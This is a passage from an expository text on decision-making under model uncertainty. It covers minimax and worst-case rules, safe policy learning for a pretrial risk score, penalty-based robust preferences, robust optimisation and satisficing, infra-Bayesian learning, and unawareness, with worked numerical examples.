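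$$\sum_x q(x)\pi(x)c(x)=\sum_x p(x)c(x)\,\frac{q(x)\pi(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Since the terms $p(x)c(x)$ add up to at most 1, this sum cannot exceed the largest of the ratios $q(x)\pi(x)/p(x)$. It reaches that value if all the mistakes fall on the kind of claim with the largest ratio. Call the largest ratio $d$. Keeping every ratio at or below $d$ requires $\pi(x)\le d\,p(x)/q(x)$, and within that limit the insurer should use the program as often as possible, because deferring costs money. The rule is therefore

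$$\pi(x)=\min\left(1,\ d\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right),$$

and its worst-case cost is

$$d+k\sum_x\max\big(0,\ q(x)-d\,p(x)\big).$$

The insurer still has to choose $d$. Raising $d$ by a small amount adds the same amount to the worst-case cost of mistakes, but saves $k$ times that amount multiplied by the training share of the claims that are still partly deferred. Until $d$ reaches 0.56, every kind of claim is partly deferred, so each unit of $d$ saves 20. Between 0.56 and 3.03, only shops and factories are, with a training share of 10%, so each unit saves 2. Beyond 3.03, only factories remain, and each unit saves 0.02, which is less than the 1 it adds. The best $d$ is therefore 3.03.

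| Kind of claim | Training probability | Predicted probability | Predicted ÷ training | Program used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Shop | 0.099 | 0.3 | 3.03 | 100% |
| Factory | 0.001 | 0.2 | 200 | 1.5% |

The insurer sends 98.5% of factory claims to an assessor, and the worst-case expected cost is

$$3.03+20\times0.2\times0.985=6.97.$$

Always deferring would cost 20, while never deferring could cost 200. The program might lose 1,000 on each factory claim even if its average loss in training was only 1.

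Using the program on 1.5% of factory claims does not raise the maximum cost of mistakes, which is already 3.03 from shop claims alone. The training limit allows an average of 1 in total, so mistakes cannot be as expensive as possible for both kinds of claim at once. Randomising helps for a similar reason in the flood example with two models, where choosing A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 lowers the largest expected regret from 4 to 2.67. But the gain for the insurer is tiny, since the worst case is 7.03 when an assessor handles every factory claim. An insurer that dislikes gambling with individual claims can reasonably send every factory claim to an assessor.

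The answer also depends on $k$, the cost of deferring. The best $d$ stays at 3.03 for $k$ between 10 and 1,000. The insurer should defer some shop claims too if $k$ is between 1 and 10, defer everything if $k$ is below 1, and never defer if $k$ is above 1,000.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The figure of 6.97 holds only if the insurer predicts the new mix accurately, because the calculation assumes the worst about costs but takes the forecast as correct. If the insurer had predicted 50% household claims, 49.9% shop claims and 0.1% factory claims, the formula would have led it never to defer, with a calculated worst case of 5.04. If factories then made up 20% of claims, the actual worst case would be 200.

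The program's cost for each kind of claim must also be the same as in training. If new machinery makes factory claims harder to assess, the old average no longer limits their cost. The total cost must be the sum of the costs of the separate claims, and how the insurer handles one claim must not change later ones. A program that underpays factories might drive them away, and one that overpays might attract fraud. Finally, the assessors must be able to take about a fifth of all claims without charging more than 20.

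The rule's decisions also depend on how the claims are described. If the description includes the date, every future claim has a training probability of zero, so the rule defers all of them. To avoid this, the insurer has to decide that the date is irrelevant, which is an assumption about extrapolation.

Better information can make the rule less cautious. If the insurer knew that no mistake could cost more than 50, the worst case of never deferring would fall from 200 to 12.9. The insurer could also collect more factory claims. If the training mix were 80% household, 10% shop and 10% factory claims, and the average cost were still no higher than 1, the program could handle every claim with a worst case of 3.

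### Keeping the existing rule as a fallback

In public policy, the fallback is often the rule already in use. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release people before trial. One part of the system adds up points for a person's age, current charge and record, and flags anyone with 4 or more points as being at elevated risk of violent crime. The highest total in the data was 6.

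The rule is deterministic, so no one with 3 points received a flag and everyone with 5 points did. Evaluating any new threshold therefore requires extrapolation. The data came from a trial of 1,891 cases that randomized whether the judge saw the scores. This allowed Ben-Michael and colleagues to estimate the effect of showing the existing scores, but not of showing different ones.

They chose the rule with the largest worst-case improvement over existing practice. The existing rule was one of the options, and its improvement over itself is zero under every model, so the chosen rule's worst-case improvement cannot be negative. If the model class contains the true model, the new rule is no worse than the old one. With sampling error, this holds only with high probability.

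For the threshold, Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that the effect of showing the scores changes only gradually with the number of points. This resembles the limit on a curve's slope in Pfister and Bühlmann's method. The largest observed change from one total to the next was 0.016 among people without a flag and 0.433 among people with one. They multiplied both figures by a factor between 1 and 10 to get the limits.

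With a factor of 3, the effect for people without a flag can change by at most 0.048 per point, so we can learn a good deal about what would happen if people with 4 or 5 points lost their flags. The limit for people with a flag is 1.3 per point, so we can learn almost nothing about what would happen if people with fewer than 4 points were flagged. The worst case could therefore support a more lenient rule but hardly a stricter one.

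How lenient the rule should be depends on how much worse a violent crime is considered than a flag. If it is considered up to 7 times as bad, the calculation raises the threshold to at least 6, even with a factor of 10. Moving it to 6 would remove 95% of flags, so a "safe" rule can be far from existing practice. With a factor of 3, the threshold returns to 4 once a violent crime is considered 13 times as bad. Showing the scores raised cash bail decisions by over 30 percentage points among people with more than 4 points, but had no meaningful effect on violent crime except among people with 6.

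The evidence for the limit of 0.016 comes from people with 0 to 3 points. A judge might react differently to a missing flag for someone with 5 points and a violent record. If so, the true effect could lie outside the class, and the guarantee would not apply.

The other parts of the system mostly stayed the same:

- **Points for each risk factor.** If the factors' effects simply add up, the data supported putting less weight on violent charges and convictions, until a violent crime cost 14 times as much as a flag. When Ben-Michael and colleagues let pairs of factors interact, they found no safe change. Their tests gave some evidence of interactions, so they warn against reading too much into the first result.
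- **Scores for missing court and for new crime.** These have six levels each, and the data contained too little information to support a change.
- **The bail recommendation.** Changes looked worthwhile when Ben-Michael and colleagues ignored sampling error, but not after they allowed for it. Only three people with a new-crime score of 3 had received a recommendation of cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for change does not show that the existing rule is good. Their criterion favours the existing rule by design. If a new rule might improve outcomes by 10 or worsen them by 1, the safe choice is to keep the old rule, because the worst-case change is negative. Minimax regret would favour the new rule, since keeping the old one risks missing a gain of 10. The guarantee also depends on how the policymaker weighs harms, so a defendant who gives more weight to the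 harm of detention could be worse off under a rule that the policymaker calls safe.

### When to plan for the worst case

Watson and Holmes argue that Wald's minimax rule has severe problems in practice. The rule assumes that nature responds to each action with the worst possible state, however implausible that state is given the evidence. This assumption is false in the flood example because the river does not respond to the council's choice.

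A single absurd model can then determine the decision. Suppose someone adds a model in which a meteorite destroys the town, with losses of 990 under A, 995 under B and 1,000 under C. Minimax loss now selects A, the defence that does worst in an extreme flood, because it costs a few million less to build. A Bayesian who gave the meteorite a one-in-a-million chance would add about 0.001 to each defence's average loss and make the same decision as before. Minimax regret would still select B because the three losses are nearly equal under the new model, but an absurd model in which they differed widely could change the choice.

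The council could leave the meteorite out, but that would require a judgement about plausibility, which the minimax rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

#### Adversaries

Minimax is easiest to defend when someone really is choosing the worst case. If one of a building's 100 doors is unlocked, a visitor who tries a door at random has a 1% chance of getting in, but a burglar who tries them all will get in. The share of locked doors is therefore a poor measure of the risk from burglars, and it makes sense for the owner to look for the weakest door.

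People often use worst-case language in situations that have no such opponent. These need different reasoning:

| Situation | What follows |
|---|---|
| Most of the available options are bad, but nobody is selecting for badness | Use the proportion. If half the designs that pass a test are unsafe, picking one at random gives a 50% risk |
| Many unlikely failures could each cause a disaster | Add them up. A hundred independent failures with a chance of 0.5% each give a 39% chance of at least one |
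| Plans usually turn out worse than expected | Correct for the usual error, such as the average cost overrun on past projects |
| A solution should work in as many conditions as possible | Assume bad conditions while designing it |

The last of these is common in cryptography. A cryptographer may assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is rarely true. The assumption is simple to work with, and a code that is secure under it is also secure when there is less eavesdropping. If no solution exists under the assumption, the designer has to find a milder one. This happens in machine learning, where no method can predict well under every logically possible pattern of data.

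Whether to plan for the worst case also depends on where extra effort helps most. Suppose a project's chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people put in more work. A little extra work then raises the chance about 25 times as much when it is 50% as when it is 99%. Someone who expects success should therefore prepare mainly for conditions worse than expected, but someone who expects failure should prepare mainly for better ones, so this argument does not always favour pessimism.

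Whether "that scenario is far-fetched" is a good objection depends on the argument for considering the scenario. The objection is good when someone wants to design a flood defence around a meteorite strike. It is weak when the concern is a burglar, who will look for unlikely ways in. It is also weak against a list of a hundred unlikely failures, unless the objector thinks their total probability is small.

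#### High stakes and missing priors

High stakes alone do not require minimax. If an extreme flood would bankrupt the town, the council can put a larger loss in the table. Suppose it raises A's loss under the extreme model from 400 to 4,000 and gives the calm and wet models equal weights. If it then chooses by average loss, it will pick A only if the extreme model's weight is below 0.05%, instead of 0.53%. The council is then much more cautious but still takes account of how likely the flood is.

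The harder case is a high loss whose probability nobody can defend. Suppose the engineers cannot agree on a weight for the extreme model but all put it between 1% and 20%. With the rest split equally, B has the lowest average throughout this range, and the council doesn't need to settle the argument. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, A is best at the bottom and B over most of the rest. The worst-case averages are then 49.5 for A, 13.8 for B and 16.2 for C, so minimax over the range of weights picks B. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied to a set of priors, and it is less extreme than acting as though the worst model were certain. (Infra-Bayesianism builds a theory of learning on sets of this kind, and other methods aim for low regret over every size of class at once.)

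The council may also know how large a loss the town can survive. If that limit is 30 million, the bounds over the three models rule out A, whose expected loss could be 400 million, but not B or C, whose expected losses are at most 25 million and 18 million. The council can then choose between these two walls by averaging over the models, which gives B the lower expected loss unless the extreme model has a weight of at least a third. If all three bounds were above 30 million, the council could still use minimax to pick a defence, but it would need to look for a fourth defence.

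## Extending minimax reasoning to wider classes of models

An analyst who distrusts a model class can enlarge it, but if the class grows to include all distributions, the bound becomes the worst possible outcome. Two business plans that could both end in bankruptcy then look equally bad, even if one fails only after a once-in-a-century accident and the other after an ordinary bad year. A method that considers every distribution is therefore useful only if it gives less weight to remote ones.

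### Penalties for distance from the posited models

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues achieve this with a penalty. Their decision maker has a list $Q$ of posited models, such as several models of the climate, and fears that none of them is correct. To evaluate an act $f$, the decision maker considers every distribution $p$ and adds to the act's expected utility a penalty for the distance between $p$ and the nearest posited model:

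$$V(f)=\min_{p}\left\{E_p[u(f)]+\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\right\}.$$

The penalty $c(p,q)$ is zero only if $p=q$. Since $V$ is a minimum, a distribution with a large penalty affects the result only if the act does very badly under it. If the penalty is infinite for every distribution outside $Q$, the formula becomes ordinary maximin over $Q$. If it is close to zero everywhere, the result is close to the unrestricted worst case.

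The easiest version to calculate comes from Hansen and Sargent and sets the penalty at $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$. A small $\lambda$ makes distant distributions cheap and so expresses a strong fear of misspecification. The minimum over all distributions then has an explicit form that uses only the posited models:

$$V(f)=\min_{q\in Q}\left\{-\lambda\log E_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big]\right\}.$$

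If a single posited model gives a gamble a 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no gain or loss, and utility is measured in money, the gamble's value is $-\lambda\log(0.99+0.01\,e^{100/\lambda})$.

| $\lambda$ | Value of the gamble | Chance of the loss in the pessimistic distribution | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | −1 | 1% | 0 |
| 50 | −3.1 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 20 | −18.1 | 60% | 2.1 |
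| 10 | −54.0 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

At $\lambda=20$, for example, the expected loss under the pessimistic distribution is 60.0, and the penalty reduces this by 41.9. At $\lambda=10$ the loss is almost certain under the pessimistic distribution, but the gamble is worth much more than −100 because the penalty is large. The value therefore still depends on the posited model. If that model had given the loss a one-in-a-million chance, the value at $\lambda=10$ would have been −0.2.

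The formula also provides a guarantee about every distribution, since a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it is taken over:

$$E_p[u(f)]\ \ge\ V(f)-\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\quad\text{for all }p.$$

With $\lambda=20$, the gamble's expected utility is at least −18.1 minus 20 times the KL divergence between the truth and the model. The bound holds however large the divergence is, but as the divergence grows, the bound soon becomes too weak to be useful.

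#### The axioms

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from axioms about two rankings. One contains the decision maker's considered judgements and may leave some pairs of acts unranked, because the posited models disagree about them. The other describes actual choices and has to rank every pair. Apart from some technical conditions, the axioms are as follows:

- If the decision maker judges one act at least as good as another, the choices follow that judgement.
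- Unless the decision maker judges an uncertain act at least as good as a sure outcome, the sure outcome is chosen. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call this caution.
- If an act is better according to each posited model taken separately, it is better given the whole list. Shortening the list never overturns a judgement.
- If two acts have the same outcome with probability 1 under every posited model, they are equally good.
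- An act is never worth more than its expected utility under a posited model or a mixture of posited models. No other distribution has this status.
- If two acts are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two.
- Suppose the decision maker mixes each of two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions. Replacing that sure outcome with another one does not change how the mixtures rank.

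Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if some utility function and some penalty represent them through the formula for $V$. For a given utility function, the penalty is unique.

The last axiom is weaker than the one Gilboa and Schmeidler used, which also requires the ranking of an act and a sure outcome to stay the same when the stakes of both shrink in proportion. That would be too strong here. At $\lambda=20$, a person would rather lose 15 for certain than take the gamble, which is worth −18.1. Halving all the stakes raises the gamble's value to −2.1, and the person then prefers it to losing 7.5 for certain. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone whose preferences never reverse in this way must act as if the posited models were trustworthy, and so apply plain maximin to them.

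The reversal happens because $\lambda$ sets the penalty on KL divergence in units of utility. Higher stakes increase the utility that can be lost under a more distant distribution but leave the penalty unchanged, so the pessimistic distribution moves further from the model. Its KL divergence from the model is 2.1 with the full stakes but only 0.17 with half the stakes. Fixing $\lambda$ therefore does not fix a radius. This may be reasonable for a person, who can worry more about the model when more is at stake, but it makes a value of $\lambda$ hard to judge without knowing the stakes.

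### Doubting the weights as well as the models

Caution is what makes the formula take the worst of the posited models. Without that axiom, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues can allow for error in each model and then average over the models with prior weights. Suppose two models give the loss of 100 a chance of 1% and 5%, and the decision maker gives them equal weight. The gamble then has these values:

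| | Average of the two models | Worse of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Models trusted ($\lambda$ infinite) | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| Models doubted ($\lambda=50$) | −8.5 | −13.9 |

Moving right across the table adds doubt about the weights, and moving down adds doubt about the models. A further parameter gives values between the two columns, so a decision maker can be confident about the weights but not the models, or the reverse.

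If every model is wrong, each has zero probability of being correct, so it is unclear what a prior weight means. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability that a model is the best approximation on the list, as measured by the chosen distance. If there are no ties, exactly one model is the best approximation, so it makes sense for the weights to add up to 1.

Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, applies this approach to statistical decisions. In his example, an official called Alice must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States based on a trial held only in Pennsylvania. She has no prior for the drug's average effect $\theta$ in the country. She also doubts the likelihood, the assumed link between $\theta$ and the trial data $x$, because patients in Pennsylvania may respond differently from patients elsewhere. She would have this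 doubt even if she could describe outcomes in Pennsylvania perfectly.

Adusumilli starts with the class that combines the assumed likelihood $p_\theta$ with every possible prior $\pi$, and then adds all models within a KL radius of it. The best decision rule $\delta$ solves

$$\min_\delta\ \max_\pi\int E_{p_\theta}\big[e^{L(\theta,\delta(x))/\lambda}\big]\,d\pi(\theta),$$

where each radius corresponds to some $\lambda$. Doubt about the prior appears as the search for the least favourable $\pi$. Doubt about the likelihood appears only in the exponential, which makes large losses count for more. Suppose $\lambda=1$, and one rule always loses 2 while another loses 0 or 3.5 with equal probability. The second rule has the lower average loss, 1.75, but the average of its exponentiated losses is 17.1, compared with 7.4 for the first.

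Adusumilli finds that, under his conditions and in large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate is optimal whatever the value of $\lambda$, so even a cautious Alice should not use a different estimator. The rule of approving the drug if its estimated effect is positive is also optimal. He attributes this to symmetry. The permitted errors in the likelihood are as large in one direction as in the other, so biasing the estimate or the decision either way would make the worst case worse. Economists often use less efficient estimators for fear of misspecification, and he concludes that this fear is not a good enough reason.

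This answers a narrower question than whether to trust the trial. If the estimated benefit is 2 percentage points and Pennsylvania could differ from the rest of the country by 5, the rule still favors approving the drug, although it could be harmful in Pennsylvania. The rule also assumes that the effect could differ by as much in either direction, but a pharmacologist might know that the trial's patients were younger than average and so likely to respond better.

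Robert and Rousseau's objection about large data sets also applies to the radius, because the radius is set for the joint distribution of all the observations. For normal observations, a radius of 0.5 allows a constant shift of 0.1 standard deviations with 100 patients, but only 0.01 with 10,000. Enrolling more people in the trial does not make Pennsylvania more like the rest of the country, so the radius would have to grow with the sample size to represent the same doubt.

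The obvious alternative is to assume that the effect in Pennsylvania is within some distance $M$ of the national effect. Adusumilli objects that $M$ depends on the scale of measurement, and that the same $M$ may not give the same protection when the effect is 0.9 as when it is 0.1. Both objections are fair, but a doctor can judge a difference of 5 percentage points between states more easily than a KL radius.

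### Guarantees that weaken with distance

Work on robust optimisation has produced guarantees of a similar kind without axioms about preferences. Suppose a water company has a forecast $p_0$ of next year's demand and can choose one of three plans. The cost of each depends on the size of the error in the forecast, which could be as much as 10 units:

| Plan | Cost if the forecast is right | Extra cost per unit of error | Cost if the error is 10 |
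|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 62 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| C | 26 | 1 | 36 |

If the company considers only errors of up to 2 units, minimax selects plan A, with a worst case of 14. This figure does not cover larger errors, and plan A does badly if one occurs.

Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski proposed a remedy in 2006, which later writers call globalised robust optimisation. The analyst keeps a set $U$ of normal conditions but also limits how fast the cost may rise outside it:

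$$L(a,p)\ \le\ t+\alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(p,U)\quad\text{for all }p.$$

Here $t$ is the guaranteed cost within $U$ and $\alpha$ is the permitted rise per unit of distance. If the company keeps $U$ at errors of up to 2 units and sets $\alpha=3$, plan A no longer qualifies, and the cheapest plan that does is plan B, with $t=16$. The company accepts a guaranteed cost 2 units higher inside $U$ in exchange for halving the rate of increase outside it.

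Robust satisficing, due to Long, Sim and Zhou, has no set of normal conditions. The analyst chooses an acceptable cost $\tau$ for the case where the forecast is right, and then looks for the action with the smallest $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$L(a,p)\ \le\ \tau+\alpha\,d(p,p_0)\quad\text{for all }p.$$

With a target of 12, plan C is too expensive even if the forecast is perfect. Plan B satisfies the inequality with $\alpha=2.8$, while plan A needs $\alpha=5$, so the company chooses B. It would have to choose A with a target of 5, and would choose C with a target of 30.

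Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, point out that the choice of target is arbitrary and that sometimes no action satisfies the inequality for any $\alpha$, which happens if the worst-case cost grows more than proportionally with distance. They also prove that, under fairly mild convexity conditions, some satisficing solution is an ordinary minimax solution for a radius that the target determines. In the example, plan A is the minimax choice for radii up to 2.7, plan B from there to 8, and plan C above 8, so each of the earlier targets corresponds to a range of radii. The method can still be useful because, as in the info-gap dispute, a manager may find it easier to defend an acceptable cost than a maximum forecast error.

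#### Regret over every size of class

Kurtz and van Parys would rather not commit to any radius. Let $W_\gamma(a)$ be the worst-case cost of an action when the error is at most $\gamma$. For each $\gamma$ they compare it with the lowest worst-case cost that anyone who knew $\gamma$ could have achieved, and look for the action with the smallest $\alpha$ such that

$$W_\gamma(a)\ \le\ \min_{a'}W_\gamma(a')+\alpha\,\phi(\gamma)\quad\text{for all }\gamma.$$

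The function $\phi$ determines how the permitted shortfall varies with the error. If $\phi=1$, the shortfall is an amount of money. If $\phi$ equals the lowest achievable worst-case cost, the shortfall is a percentage of that cost.

| Plan | Shortfall at $\gamma=0$ | At $\gamma=5$ | At $\gamma=10$ | Largest amount | Largest percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 26 | 26 | **72%** |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 | **8** | 400% |
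| C | 24 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 1,200% |

Plan B is best when the shortfall is measured in money, and it is never more than 8 units above the lowest achievable worst case. Plan A is best in percentage terms, because a shortfall of 8 is four times the cost of 2 that was achievable with a perfect forecast. Kurtz and van Parys describe the choice of $\phi$, which determines the plan here, as a design judgement.

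Their method compares worst cases with worst cases, whereas ordinary minimax regret compares an action with the best one for each individual $p$. In their example, a company places a delivery hub to minimise the average squared distance to its customers, when the distribution of customers may differ from the predicted one. Ordinary regret includes the savings that the company misses if its customers turn out to be conveniently placed, which gives it an incentive to plan for that favourable case. Their method removes this incentive. The location with the smallest maximum regret had a higher worst-case cost, at every radius, than the location chosen by trusting the prediction.

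The guarantee covers all radii at once, so people who disagree about the forecast can use it with their own probabilities. Someone who thinks that the error has a 90% chance of being at most 5 units, and a 99% chance of being at most 10, can conclude from it that plan B will cost at most 33 with probability 90% and at most 44 with probability 99%. (The cost table gives tighter limits of 25 and 40, but in a larger problem the general guarantee may be all that is available.)

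The method still needs a largest possible error or a suitable $\phi$. If errors could reach 30 units, plan B could cost 44 more than plan C, and C would have the smallest maximum shortfall in money. The choice changes when the largest error passes 20. With no limit on the error, only plan C has a finite shortfall, so the extremes again determine the decision unless $\phi$ grows with $\gamma$. Kurtz and van Parys also do not promise that $\alpha$ will be small. A large $\alpha$ means that no action comes close to the best worst case at every radius.

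They prove that the shortfall is modest in one case. Suppose an unknown share of a data set is corrupt, and someone who knew the share could estimate a quantity with an error margin of 0.3. Their method with the percentage version of $\phi$ generalises a technique that Lepskii published in 1993. It does not require the share, and with high probability the error of its estimate is at most about 0.6, twice that margin. But the analyst cannot report a margin of 0.6, because calculating the 0.3 requires knowing the share. As before, an honest interval cannot adapt to the quality of the data, even though the estimate does.

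### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All these methods start from complete models and allow for errors in them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy began, instead uses hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Kosoy explain that they want to handle environments more complex than the learner. A learning program that is part of the world cannot contain an exact model of it, so a Bayesian program of this kind has to spread its prior over hypotheses that are all false.

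A simple infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions. For an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions, the set might contain every distribution that gives red a chance from 30% to 70%. Someone who judges bets by their worst case over this set will pay at most 30 for a bet that pays 100 on red, and at most 30 for the same bet on black. If they used a single distribution, the two prices would add up to 100.

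Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0. The hypothesis contains all distributions with this property, whatever they imply about the remaining bits. An agent that accepts the hypothesis can bet safely on the predictable bits and decline bets on the others. The hypothesis would still be true if the other bits came from a process far too complicated for the agent to model.

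The agent can hold several such hypotheses $K_1,K_2,\dots$ with prior weights $w_i$. It evaluates an action by averaging the worst cases:

$$V(a)=\sum_i w_i\min_{P\in K_i}E_P[u(a)].$$

This has the same structure as the averaged version of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' criterion, but uses sets with sharp boundaries instead of penalties. The main difference is where the sets come from. A penalty allows for small errors around a complete model, while a credal set can be very wide in some respects and precise in others.

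As data arrive, the agent has to learn which set applies. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) contrasts this with a related approach called smoothed online learning, in which the learner knows the set from the start. For some collections of hypotheses, a sufficiently patient agent can learn well enough to obtain a guarantee. If the true environment belongs to any $K_i$ in the collection, the agent's long-run expected utility satisfies

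$$E[u]\ \ge\ \max_a\min_{P\in K_i}E_P[u(a)]-\varepsilon,$$

where $a$ now stands for a whole policy and $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend as an introduction, describes one use of this idea. An agent can group many detailed states of its environment together, remain agnostic about how they change within a group, and still have a performance guarantee for the full problem.

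#### Why sets of distributions are not enough

Updating such a hypothesis takes some care. In another of Diffractor and Vanessa's examples, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says; if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

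Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly right, so the open question is what to say after heads. Before the toss, the expected earnings are:

| Plan for heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what it can still earn. Each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0 and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

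To avoid this, the agent has to remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. This contributes 0.5 to the expected earnings in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, and adding these amounts back restores the table above. The full theory therefore attaches such an offset to each measure in a hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the offset as the reason the theory is more than an application of credal sets.

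#### An objection and a reply

In an online discussion of the theory, one critic doubted that worst-case reasoning was a sensible basis for choosing policies. The critic pointed out that a person might, in the worst case, have a stroke within seconds, but nobody plans a day around that. The usual defence is that there is no reliable average to use instead. The critic replied that "you don't have the worst case either" if the truth may lie outside the hypotheses under consideration.

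Defenders replied that the theory gives the agent a prior over hypotheses, so the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. If it learns a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, for example, it will plan accordingly. They added that a Bayesian with limited computing power must assume the whole world is simple enough to model, whereas their agent only needs the world to have some simple properties it can use.

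The town council's problem shows how the prior helps. Adding a meteorite to the council's list of models switched the minimax choice from C, the wall with floodgates, to A, the low bank. If the council instead treats the three river models as one hypothesis with a weight of 99%, and the meteorite as another with 1%, the weighted worst-case losses are 405.9 for A, 34.7 for B and 27.8 for C. C therefore remains the choice, and would do so until the meteorite's weight reached 58%. If the meteorite caused the same loss under every defence, it would not affect the choice at any weight below 100%.

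This answers the complaint about excessive pessimism well, though the council has to supply the weights and decide which models belong together in a hypothesis. It answers the critic's other point less well, because the inequality requires the truth to lie in at least one of the sets. Partial hypotheses make this easier to achieve, since "every other bit is 0" is true of many more worlds than any complete model, though every hypothesis in a prior may still be false. Adding a hypothesis that contains every distribution prevents this, but it guarantees only the best unrestricted worst case, which is the bound everyone was trying to improve on.

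### Impossible events and unlisted states

Each method replaces the question of which models to include with a question about how much a model's distance should matter, and the answer can affect the result just as strongly. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also consider a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. For the gamble with a 1% chance of losing 100, this gives a value of

$$-1-\frac{99}{2\lambda},$$

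where 99 is the variance. At $\lambda=50$ the value is −2.0, not far from the −3.1 of the KL version. At $\lambda=10$ it is −6.0, compared with −54. The two penalties are almost the same for distributions close to the model and differ only for distant ones, where the analyst has least to go on. The axioms leave both available.

The KL penalty is infinite for any distribution that allows an event every posited model rules out, so it excludes such distributions, as KL neighbourhoods do. In the example, if the model gave no chance of losing 100, the gamble would be worth 0, however fearful the decision maker. This follows from the axiom that two acts are equally good if they have the same outcome with probability 1 under every posited model. Suppose two sea walls at Fukushima had cost the same and performed identically against tsunamis from every source on the engineers' list, but only one could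 also have stopped a wave from the missing source. An engineer who followed the axiom would have been indifferent between them.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that their theorem still holds without this axiom, and the penalty then need not be infinite for such events. It could instead depend on the distance that probability moves, as in a Wasserstein neighbourhood. If the penalty is 20 per unit of distance, and the loss of 100 lies 3 units from anything the model allows, moving all the probability there incurs a penalty of 60 and the gamble is worth −40. If the loss lies 5 or more units away, the gamble is worth 0 again. The analyst must then say how far a disaster is from ordinary conditions, which may be no easier than giving it a probability. Robust satisficing has the same limitation, because its inequality does not restrict the loss under models infinitely far from the forecast.

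A probability distribution is defined over a set of states, so even a distance that allows every listed event leaves out events that nobody has listed. The unrestricted worst case leaves them out too, because "all distributions" means all distributions over the states that the analyst has described.

Economists and philosophers call this condition unawareness. In 2013, Karni and Vierø proposed a theory of how a rational person should revise beliefs after discovering a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes states that the evidence has ruled out and scales up the rest. Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, adds the new state and scales down the old ones, keeping the ratios between them the same. If the council had given its calm, wet and extreme models probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, then learned of an unsafe dam upstream and gave that possibility 5%, the other probabilities would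 become 57%, 28.5% and 9.5%. The rule does not determine the 5%, and it applies only after the discovery.

In later work, Karni and Vierø considered people who know that their list may be incomplete. Such a person can add an entry for consequences still unknown, with its own probability and utility. This entry would not affect the council's choice if an unforeseen event were equally bad under every defence, but it could if one design were easier to change later. Suppose a wall that the town can raise in future costs 1 million more, and the council puts the chance of an unforeseen event at 2%. The extra cost is then worthwhile on average if the adjustable wall would save at least 50 million in such an event. The council has to estimate both the chance and the saving without knowing what the event would be.
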